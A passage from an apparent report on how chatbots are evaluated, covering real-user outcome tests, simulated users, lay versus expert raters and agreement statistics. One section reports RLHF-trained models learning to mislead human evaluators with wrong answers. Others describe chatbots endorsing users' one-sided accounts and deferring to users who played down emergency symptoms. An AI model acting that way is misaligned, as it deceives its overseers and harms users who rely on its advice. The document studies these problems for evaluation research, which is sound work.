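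Two people can also get different replies to the same prompt, because chatbot apps may draw on what they have stored about each user. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy back the replies. The researchers also gave the prompts to the same models offline, without any user's history.

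On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, replies varied more across real users' accounts than offline. When asked to recommend companies, the offline models named Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in users' accounts. On one medical exam question, the replies in users' accounts included all four possible answers, but the researchers had deliberately picked exam questions on which the offline replies also varied.

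Some of this variation may come from other differences between the apps and the offline versions, such as hidden instructions that the companies add. But Wang and colleagues also added other people's chat histories or made-up user profiles to the offline prompts. On 23 percent of 514 exam questions, GPT-4o mini with an added history gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten offline attempts without one. Exam scores varied across simulated users by about as much as the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on a public leaderboard.

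An expert who grades a reply from a fresh account may therefore be grading one that few users would get. The study does not show whether personal histories made the advice better or worse for participants, because they only pasted in the researchers' questions and did not act on the replies.

### Simulated users as a substitute

Since recruiting people takes time and money, many developers have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, instructing it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, far more often than real participants did. They were also too uniform, since for 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right next step or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated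 to how often real people did, and their choices of next step only weakly predicted real people's choices.

Larger comparisons suggest why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little of real users' frustration or ambiguity, so the chatbots succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), people described a layout to a model a bit at a time, while most models giving the instructions described all of it in their first message. The models following the instructions reproduced the layout less accurately when the instructions came from people.

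Simulated users can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is, so evaluators can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users made chatbots look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulators matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well.

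Training a simulator on real conversations makes it better at predicting real users' results. When Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data and tested it on new questions, the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. Without this training, the simulator predicted users' results less well than the models' own prose answers did. But the training data has to come from an outcome test with real people.

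Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how common they are. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya with simulated users instructed to push back and play down their symptoms. Local experts had checked the users' habits and constraints against real conversations. The chatbots recognized emergencies at first but then deferred to the users. One agreed that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks "can be normal" after the simulated user said that babies sleep a lot. Developers can fix such a fault before release without knowing how many real patients would trigger it.

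### Running an outcome test

An outcome test needs a decision for which experts can name a right answer in advance. Bean and colleagues had three doctors agree on the next step and four others list the conditions independently, which guards against scenarios that are clear only to the people who wrote them. If experts can't agree, or if the right choice depends on what the patient values, matching an answer key is the wrong measure.

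The evaluator can assign participants a problem or let them bring their own. An assigned scenario has a known answer, carries no medical risk and allows comparison between people on the same case. But participants have no pain or fear, and they read their symptoms in a text that someone else has organized. People with their own problem behave more naturally, but the evaluator may never learn the right answer. For example, fewer than one in ten users of Breda and colleagues' chatbot reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

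The result can depend on what the control group is allowed to use. In *ChatBench*, people first answered without any aids and then consulted the chatbot, which led them to correct 54 percent of their wrong answers and change only 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. That comparison shows a benefit over having no aids, whereas the control group of Bean and colleagues could use search engines and the health service's website. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes 106 earlier experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, in which people with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A test of a product that will compete with web search should let the control group search the web.

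Evaluators also need enough participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

answers, where *p* is the share of correct answers. With 600 answers per group and about 43 percent correct, as in the medical experiment, *d* comes to eight percentage points. Bean and colleagues could easily have missed a benefit of four points, which would have taken about 2,400 answers per group to detect.

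Finally, the evaluator should keep the conversations, because they can show why a chatbot did not help. Bean and colleagues used theirs to find that participants had left out symptoms and passed over correct suggestions, two problems that need different fixes.

A test like this can use both lay people and experts. In the medical experiment, seven doctors set the standard, so the 1,298 members of the public who took part did not have to judge whether the medical advice was sound. Their participation also meant that the doctors did not have to guess what a patient would make of it.

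The main drawbacks of having people act on answers are narrow coverage and slow results. Ten scenarios about common conditions reveal little about rare diseases, whereas Draelos and colleagues had physicians grade replies to 222 questions. Participants' fees in the medical experiment were only about £2,900, but the researchers also needed doctors to write and check the scenarios and software to run the conversations. They released a first version of the results in April 2025, six months after the last participant finished, and the journal article followed in February 2026. A company could work faster, but it still can't run such a test on every version of a chatbot it considers. It makes more sense to use ratings and simulated users to weed out bad versions and save the outcome test for the version the company plans to release.

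## Sorting the qualities lay raters can judge from those they miss

Ratings can weed out bad versions of a chatbot only if the raters notice their faults. Raters can detect some faults from their own reactions. If a rater can't follow a reply, for example, it is unclear to at least one person. Other faults are visible only to someone who knows what the reply leaves out, such as the danger of giving water to a newborn. Empathy and flattery fall somewhere in between, because everyone can read the words but people disagree about whether they are empathetic or flattering.

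### Clarity and tone

Lay raters can tell when a sentence confuses them, but they may not notice when an easy sentence tells them nothing. Experts who reviewed a language model's lifestyle advice for *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026) raised clarity in about half of their remarks. In 22 remarks, they objected that the wording was harder than B1, which the researchers treat as basic Dutch. They also picked out phrases like "listen to your own body", which sound clear but leave readers to work out what to do. Experts can therefore catch some unclear wording before any reader sees it. Asking lay raters what they would do after reading the answer is a better way to catch the rest than asking whether they found it clear.

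The same experts disagreed with one another about tone. People can tell without training whether a reply sounds cold or patronizing to them, and training does not seem to give experts a common standard for judging tone. A company that wants to know how its users will react to a chatbot's tone has to ask people similar to those users.

When judges score casual conversations, it may not matter much who they are. Finch and colleagues had students, crowd workers and chatbot developers score conversations on eight qualities, including grammar, relevance, emotional understanding and how engaging the chatbot was. For each pair of chatbots, the researchers measured the gap between the scores each group gave them, in standard deviations. Excluding the developers, the groups' gaps rarely differed by more than 0.2, which is small by the usual conventions. The developers saw larger gaps between chatbots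 than anyone else, perhaps because their scores were more extreme where they disagreed with the others.

However, the groups often disagreed about individual conversations, and Krippendorff's alpha rarely exceeded 0.5. The four chatbots date from 2020 and 2021 and were built for chatting. None of the eight qualities required a judge to know whether advice was sound, so the result is weak evidence about medical or legal answers.

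### Empathy

A reply can show empathy in its wording, for example by asking how the person is coping, or it can leave the person feeling understood. Trained judges are better at spotting empathetic wording, but it is much less certain that they are better at telling whether the person felt understood.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and language models judge 200 conversations in which one party shared a problem and the other, usually a human, offered support. The judges used four questionnaires with a total of 21 items. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 items. The median kappa was 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, compared with 0.58 between pairs of experts.

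In one set of conversations, experts judged some supporters dismissive, but in 48 percent of those cases at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One supporter had written "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as universal. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers give credit for good intentions. In another set, an hour of training did not raise crowd workers' agreement to the experts' level, and averaging several crowd ratings did not raise it to that level either.

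In one of the four sets, the people seeking support also rated the replies to the problems they had shared. On six of the nine items, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to the support seekers' ratings (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' were (0.11). These items asked how far a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for. The person's own answer is the obvious standard for that, and the experts predicted it badly. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd workers and the support seekers may both have been generous. Kappa can be higher when two groups use the same part of the scale, so they could match fairly well without liking the same replies. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would help to show whether they liked the same ones or were only similarly generous.

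Lay raters are not always generous to chatbots, though. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer the patients' messages from 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 Chinese oncologists. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then judged both sets of replies. For requests to explain a symptom or test result, the oncologist judges rated empathy as great or excellent in 76 percent of the chatbot's replies and 6 percent of the physicians'. The patient judges gave those ratings to 57 percent of the chatbot's replies and 62 percent of the physicians'. On treatment decisions, the patient judges' median empathy score was 2 out of 5 for the chatbot and 4 for the physicians, while the oncologist judges' median was 3 for both.

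Bai and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's long replies seemed caring to oncologists but made patients search for the information they needed. This guess is plausible because the patients were in treatment and had sent similar messages to their own oncologists, whereas the crowd workers in the other study were reading about strangers' troubles.

What raters believe about the author also affects the score. For Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, 1,454 American adults each read one patient's question from Reddit and one reply, and rated the reply as if they were the patient. The researchers varied both who had really written it and whom they named as the author:

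| Average empathy score (1–5) | Raters thought a physician wrote it | Raters thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Naming a physician as the author added about a third of a point, and scores for quality and trust followed the same pattern. The real author mattered more, with ChatGPT's replies scoring about a point higher whichever author participants thought had written them. The size of the label's effect is a little uncertain because the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers kept only participants who remembered which author they had been told about, and the final sample had twice as many people in the "physician" groups as in the "chatbot" groups.

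Most evaluators hide who or what wrote each answer to keep the comparison fair. But people who use a chatbot know they are talking to one, so a blind panel may overestimate how empathetic users will find the answers. If the aim is to predict users' reactions, raters should be told which answers come from a chatbot.

An empathy score can also reflect what raters think of the advice. In the study from urban India, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, participants compared two chatbots whose conversations were nearly identical except for the treatment they recommended. Some described the one that prescribed more medicine as "more empathetic" or "more human".

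### Completeness

Anyone who has asked three questions can check whether a reply answers all three, but it takes training to notice that the reply omits something the person did not know to ask about.

Bai and colleagues asked the patients whether a reply addressed all of the patient's questions, and the oncologists whether it omitted anything clinically significant. On treatment decisions, the oncologists considered 98 percent of the chatbot's replies and 97 percent of the physicians' fully complete. The patients rated only 65 percent of the chatbot's replies as at least moderately complete, against 88 percent of the physicians'. Both groups could be right, because a reply can list every relevant consideration and still not tell a patient which treatment to choose.

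Lay raters and experts sometimes agree. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialists in inflammatory bowel disease and three patients with the disease compared two answers to each of 263 common questions, one from a book written mostly by doctors and one from GPT-3.5. Both groups considered the chatbot's answers more complete. The chatbot usually wrote a short introduction, a list and a conclusion, a format that looks thorough even when something important is missing. The agreement would be more convincing if someone had first listed what each answer needed to contain and then counted how many of those items it included.

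### Factual accuracy

Without outside help, a lay rater can catch a reply that contradicts itself or something they already know, but they have to judge anything else by how the reply sounds.

In Yan and colleagues' study, the specialists found the doctors' answers more accurate, while the patients found ChatGPT's slightly more accurate. The researchers put this down to the patients' lack of professional knowledge, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. There were only six judges, and the three specialists had co-written the paper. The specialists' preference had a p-value of 0.02, yet the researchers dismissed a p-value of 0.03 elsewhere in the study because they had run so many tests. Nobody checked the answers against medical guidelines, so the only evidence that the specialists were right is their own opinion.

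Across all six judges, scores for the accuracy and completeness of ChatGPT's answers had a correlation of 0.76, which may help explain what the patients did. More complete answers may contain fewer errors, but raters who can't check the facts may also take thoroughness as a sign of accuracy.

Participants in a study in Bangalore, India, often preferred chatbot advice that went against medical guidelines. Researchers showed 100 adults on a campus pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a small child's diarrhea and a tension headache. Both chatbots always reached the same correct diagnosis. One gave the recommended treatment, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other gave a treatment that is common in India but goes against guidelines: an antibiotic for the cold, antidiarrheal medicine for the child and an injection for the headache. Fifty-four percent of participants chose the chatbot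 that went against guidelines in at least two of the three cases, which is not clearly different from an even split. The share was 72 percent among people with no more than twelve years of schooling and 36 percent among those with a degree. Only two of the 100 participants defended the recommended treatment by saying that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

The researchers then showed another 100 people the same conversations with a short explanation added before the recommended treatment. For the cold, it explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. With these explanations, 85 percent preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines. Lay people can evidently use a reason when they are given one. But the study did not test a fluent explanation in favor of the antibiotic, which might have persuaded them just as well. A lay panel's preference for well-explained advice is therefore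 weak evidence that the explanation is true.

The cancer study seems to show the opposite, because its patients were harder on the chatbot than the oncologists were. On treatment decisions, they rated only about half of its replies as at least moderately trustworthy. This is good evidence against the idea that fluent prose wins over every lay reader. But the patients' trust did not follow the error rates:

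| | Explanations: physicians | Explanations: GPT-4 | Decisions: physicians | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in which oncologists found errors | 4.9% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Replies patients rated at least moderately trustworthy | 77% | 78% | 93% | 51% |

GPT-4 made more errors than the physicians, and the gap was larger in explanations than in decisions. Yet patients trusted its explanations as much as the physicians' and trusted its decisions far less. The paper reports the difference in explanation errors as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 180 errors against the physicians' 117 in equal numbers of replies.

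The patients may have been reacting to something real other than errors. Many of the messages came from existing patients, who leave out their history because their oncologist knows it. GPT-4 had no access to that history and no way to get it. If its advice was generic as a result, a cancer patient could well notice without being able to tell whether any sentence was false. The published figures don't show whether the patients trusted replies that contained errors less than the others.

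Even trained judges can share a preference without finding the same errors. For Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three physicians with one, four and 23 years of experience compared answers to 70 questions that health professionals had sent to a German drug information service. One answer came from the service and the other from GPT-3.5. All three physicians preferred the service's answer at least 97 percent of the time, and their preferences agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.94). They agreed much less about which answers contained false information (alpha 0.49):

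| Physician's experience | Preferred the service's answer | Found false information in the chatbot's answers | Found false information in the service's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 46% | 6% |
| 4 years | 97% | 33% | 7% |
| 23 years | 100% | 56% | 17% |

The most experienced physician found the most errors, but the one with four years of experience found fewer in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did. Some of the "errors" in the service's answers were omissions, so the three raters may also have had different ideas of what counts as false. They agreed less on the quality of the language than expected by chance.

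The study had no lay raters, so it can't show which answers they would have preferred. It does suggest that choosing the better of two answers takes less expertise than finding what is wrong with the worse one, at least when the answers differ greatly in quality. However, the physicians recognized nearly all of the chatbot's answers as machine-written despite the blinding, so distrust of chatbots may partly explain their near-unanimous preference. Evaluators who want to count a chatbot's errors should ask judges to mark them, because a preference between two answers doesn't show how many errors either contains.

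### Safety

Dangerous advice can look sensible. In the cancer study, a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, and GPT-4 attributed the pain to a musculoskeletal problem. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. Most people with a sore back have a musculoskeletal problem, so a healthy lay rater would have little reason to object.

In Bai and colleagues' study, only the oncologists rated safety, and they judged that 2.9 percent of GPT-4's replies about treatment decisions could harm the patient, compared with 1.5 percent of the physicians' replies. The researchers had first removed the chatbot's disclaimers and its usual recommendations to seek professional advice, so its replies may have looked less safe than those a real user would get.

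Lay raters can still help assess safety, but they can't reliably confirm that a reply contains no danger. They can check a reply for a particular warning once an expert has specified it, and they can report what they would do after reading the reply, which may reveal a dangerous misunderstanding.

Experts do not provide a fixed standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated chatbot replies about mental health on a five-point scale, and their averages ranged from 3.64 for the strictest rater to 4.19 for the most lenient. The strictest rater saw more potential for harm and less therapeutic value than the others, and put more weight on cultural context. The experts' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so they seem to have relied on a general sense of risk instead of judging the two separately. A safety score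 from a single expert therefore depends on which expert gave it, though it would take a separate test to tell whether a gap like this one is noise or a difference in standards.

### Flattery

Chatbot flattery is often less obvious than a compliment. If someone describes a quarrel with their sister, the chatbot can agree that the sister was selfish after hearing only one side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people notice this kind of flattery.

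They distinguished three things a supportive reply can do. It can *soothe* the person, for example by treating their feelings as understandable. It can *reframe* the situation by offering another way to see it. Or it can *endorse* the person's reading of events by agreeing with their explanation of what happened, sharing their moral judgment of other people, or intensifying the emotion. A reply can soothe someone without endorsing their reading, though the two can sound equally warm.

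The researchers collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two model judges scored the replies. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the uninstructed ones. But the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the reverse. The share of replies that agreed with the user's explanation of events was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist.

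For the comparison with people, two raters from a university counseling program independently checked 60 of the replies for each behavior. Ninety-four American adults recruited online each read one post and its three replies in random order, then filled in a lay version of the same checklist. Each reply got about three lay ratings, and a behavior counted as present if the majority marked it.

Two measures describe how well the lay majority did. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that raters catch, and *specificity* is the share of cases without the behavior that they correctly leave unmarked:

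sensitivity = cases caught / (cases caught + cases missed)

specificity = correctly left unmarked / (correctly left unmarked + false alarms)

Raters who marked the behavior in every answer would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so neither figure means much alone. A "real case" here is one in which both trained raters found the behavior. Both found endorsement in 30 cases, and the lay majority caught 18 of them, a sensitivity of 60 percent.

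| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the lay majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity of the lay majority | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between individual lay raters (intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The lay raters tended to see comfort where the trained raters saw none, and to miss endorsement. If 30 of every 100 replies contained a particular kind of endorsement, a lay panel would, at these rates, flag 28 replies, 18 of them correctly, and pass 72, of which 12 would contain it. If only five of every 100 replies contained it, the panel would flag about 16, roughly three of them correctly. Lay flags would then be useful mainly for choosing which replies an expert should read, and the expert would still never see two of the five replies that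 contained the endorsement.

The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was well within the half point that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Yet the raters could tell the styles apart to some extent, identifying the chatbot's role 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. They may have missed the extra endorsement, or noticed it and not minded. Either way, a company that chose between the two by their helpfulness scores would not learn that one took the user's side more often.

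The 60 percent figure rests on only 30 cases, so the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 42 and 75 percent. The cases also came from at most 60 replies, and one reply could supply up to three cases, one each for its explanation, moral judgment and emotional tone.

A more serious problem is that the trained raters themselves agreed only weakly about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Counting only the cases on which both agreed makes the standard firmer, but it also makes the 12 misses harder to excuse, because these were presumably the clearer cases. The lay raters look better when their scores are averaged. Their average score for endorsement agreed with the trained raters' average at a kappa of 0.41, about the same as the agreement between the two trained raters. This doesn't make a lay panel the equal of an expert, because averaging cancels out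 some individual quirks. The two model judges agreed more closely with the trained raters' average, at 0.63 and 0.65.

The lay raters were also judging replies to strangers. The person who wrote the post might be better at noticing endorsement, since they know what they left out, or worse, since a reply that agrees with their account may just seem correct to them. Chi and colleagues did not test this or measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. The study shows that lay people often overlook a behavior that developers may want to monitor.

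### Better writing and harder errors

In *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter suggested that lay judgments become less useful as language models improve. He thought that either the remaining problems are too subtle for lay people or fluent text misleads them.

He based this on *Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023), a study he co-authored. Nine laypeople and nine experts in motivational interviewing, a style of counseling, judged whether "reflections" were coherent and fitted the conversation. In a reflection, the therapist tells the client what the therapist has understood. The correlation between the two groups' judgments was 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2, an early and clumsy model, and 0.44 for those by GPT-3.

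The correlation could have dropped even if the laypeople judged just as well, because the experts considered 82 percent of GPT-3's reflections coherent, compared with 38 percent of GPT-2's. When nearly all reflections pass, the ratings vary little, and a few stray votes can lower the correlation. The experts' agreement with one another also fell, from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 to 0.04, which is unlikely to mean that they became worse at recognizing coherence. On Randolph's kappa, which is less sensitive to lopsided votes, the experts barely changed (0.45 to 0.42), while the laypeople fell from 0.42 to 0.30. Reiter's explanation may therefore account for some of the drop, but probably not much. Wu and colleagues concluded that laypeople can be trusted to judge coherence.

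A narrower version of the hypothesis seems more likely to be right. In the GPT-3 round, no reflection was labeled "malformed" or "off-topic" by a majority of either its lay or its expert judges. Lay people can still recognize such faults, but newer models' replies seldom contain them. The remaining faults are false claims, missing warnings and misplaced agreement, which lay people were never good at finding. A direct test would plant the same errors in clumsy and fluent replies and compare the number of errors that lay people and experts catch in each.

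The study also found that judges rate a reply relative to the others they are reading. The same reflections by human therapists got lower scores when they appeared among GPT-3's than among GPT-2's, and the effect was stronger for laypeople. Lay scores from different rounds are therefore hard to compare. To find out whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the last, an evaluator should have the same people rate a mix of replies from both.

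### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human approval as a reward, so a model can learn to exploit whatever its raters overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that, in experiments with question answering and programming, the trained models learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

The researchers then trained the models again with a perfect reward, given only if an answer was correct or a program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained itself, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure".

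Developers have since made more use of rubrics and of tasks that a program can check, which depend less on a rater's general impression. This helps most where an answer is plainly right or wrong, which is not the case for emotional support. Chi and colleagues' results from September 2026 show that a recent model, GPT-5.6, still endorses users' readings of events fairly often, with the three kinds of endorsement appearing in 19 to 40 percent of its replies. Their study did not examine whether training on approval was the cause. But training a model on helpfulness scores like those from the study's lay raters would do little to discourage endorsement, because those raters scored the friend, who endorsed more, no lower than the therapist.

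## Testing whether a panel measures what it is meant to measure

Evaluators usually check a panel by measuring how well its members agree. This check is inexpensive because it requires no data beyond the ratings, but for the same reason it can't detect a mistake that all the raters share.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers that raters judge the same way. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations between chatbots and people who might be suicidal. The clinicians agreed on 48 percent of ratings of how well the chatbot detected risk and on 36 percent of ratings of how it responded to that risk.

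Percentages mislead when one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters each flag five of 100 answers as unsafe, and only one answer gets a flag from both. They agree on 92 answers, since both flag one and both pass 91. But if each had picked five answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

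Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If each rater had flagged half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 92 matches would have given a kappa of 0.84. Comparing a kappa for a rare fault with one for a common fault is therefore risky. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later study of the VERA-MH test, similarly says that clinicians' agreement varied across qualities partly because of differences in how common each rating was.

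Cohen's kappa compares two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, as with kappa. By a common convention, 0.80 is good and 0.67 is the lowest acceptable value. Alpha can be negative, for example when one rater is consistently much stricter than another. Such a difference doesn't lower their correlation, so two raters can have a perfect correlation and a poor alpha.

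Averaging several raters gives a steadier score than asking one. If R_1 is the reliability of a single rater, estimated by correlating the ratings of two members of the same panel, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

R_k = k·R_1 / (1 + (k − 1)·R_1)

The formula assumes that each rating has a part shared by all the raters and a part specific to the person who gave it. Averaging cancels out much of the individual part and leaves the shared part, which includes anything the raters respond to alike, even a common bias. Adding raters therefore makes the average more reliable but does not reduce that bias.

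### Two reliable panels that did not match

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had two panels rate the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 computer systems had produced from 100 news articles. Three experts who had written papers on automatic summarization scored every summary. The other panel consisted of crowd workers recruited from English-speaking countries for their long records of approved work, and five of them scored each summary. Both panels received the same instructions and scored coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

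One article was about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. The panels gave three of its summaries these average scores:

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Says it was "caught on camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

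The experts' scores show which summary had which problem, while the crowd's scores are all close to the middle of the scale. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two panels' average scores across the whole dataset, and they used the experts' scores in the rest of their work. Later researchers also used the experts' scores. *HaRiM+* (2022) calls this choice plausible because the experts' agreement improved after further instruction.

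But a reanalysis in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) showed that the crowd workers also agreed with one another. For coherence, the reliability of a single crowd worker (R_1) was 0.493, so the reliability of the five workers' average was 5 × 0.493 / (1 + 4 × 0.493), or 0.83. The reliability of the three experts' average was 0.79. The two panels' averages correlated at only 0.04, whereas they would have correlated at about √(0.83 × 0.79), or 0.81, if noise had been the only difference between the panels.

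To see what each panel was responding to, Narayanan calculated *eta squared* (η²), the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains:

η² = variation between the group averages / total variation

For example, if every system's summaries had the same average score, η² for systems would be zero. Random scores give a slightly higher η², about (groups − 1) / (summaries − 1), because group averages differ slightly by chance. With 1,600 summaries, that comes to 0.009 for the 16 systems and 0.062 for the 100 articles.

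| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the experts' average | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Reliability of the crowd's average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Correlation between the two averages | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| η² for systems: experts | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| η² for systems: crowd | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| η² for articles: experts | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
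| η² for articles: crowd | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The crowd's scores varied with the article but differed between systems no more than random scores would, so they could not help a developer choose the best of the 16 systems. Whether a model judge looks good also depends on the panel it is compared with. Narayanan tested one whose coherence scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' and 0.03 with the crowd's.

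Nobody knows why the panels diverged. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowd workers let a general impression influence all four scores. Narayanan found some sign of this, but the crowd's overall scores hardly correlated with the experts' either (0.07). Summary length did not explain the crowd's scores. The workers' average scores were about 83 percent reliable, but the articles account for at most 16 percent of the variation in them, so the articles do not explain most of what the workers agreed on.

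A mix-up in the data could produce the same pattern. If the crowd's scores were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still seem to agree and scores would still differ between articles, while any differences between systems would disappear. This is speculation, and neither paper reports such a mistake. But Narayanan checked the data partly by reproducing published agreement figures, which this mix-up would not change. The workers' agreement gave no sign of a problem, whatever the cause.

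The result is also weak evidence of how often lay panels fail, since it comes from one dataset of news summaries by systems that predate today's chatbots. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second, while the crowd rated once and alone. The experts may also be wrong. Narayanan warns against treating the result as proof that crowd workers do poor work, and found that only SummEval itself, among 13 datasets, allows this comparison for individual items. Most of the others merge their raters' labels, never had two separate groups, or lack several systems to compare.

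How closely crowd and expert ratings appear to agree depends on the statistic used. In a later analysis of the same data, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of −0.39 between the two groups' fluency ratings, although the correlation was close to zero. The two statistics probably differ because the experts gave most systems an average fluency rating above 4.7, while the crowd seems to have given much lower ratings.

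### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers had met a similar problem earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. Machines produced most of the translations, and people produced the rest.

For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten. The crowd ranked them second and seventh, and gave first place to a machine that the professionals ranked seventh. For English to German, the panels agreed more closely, with both placing the same two human translations at the top and the same two machines at the bottom. But the crowd's averages spanned only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

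A separate group of professionals marked each error in the translations instead of giving an overall score, and their ranking nearly matched the first professional group's. This is better evidence of validity than agreement within one panel, because different people reached a similar ranking by a different method. Still, translators may share tastes, and their preference for translations by people is perhaps unsurprising. The crowd also gave only one rating per segment, while each professional group gave three, so some of the crowd's odd rankings among close competitors may be noise.

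In one of the English-to-German translations, linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth, below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, the crowd was judging similarity to the original sentence more than quality, and could have done so very consistently.

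### Experts under the same tests

After the first round, SummEval's experts had an alpha of 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49. Anyone choosing a panel by agreement alone would have picked the crowd. The experts then looked at each other's scores and reconsidered those on which they differed most, and their alpha rose to 0.71.

Some of this may be learning. An expert who overlooked the absurd manhole cover would have good reason to lower the score after a colleague's rating drew attention to it. But some may be conformity. Experts had to recheck a score mainly when it differed from a colleague's by more than two points and the other two experts' scores were close, which put pressure on the expert in the minority, whether right or wrong. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they encouraged the experts to stay critical. Having each expert score a new batch of summaries alone would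 have shown whether they had learned a common standard or only settled their differences over the first batch.

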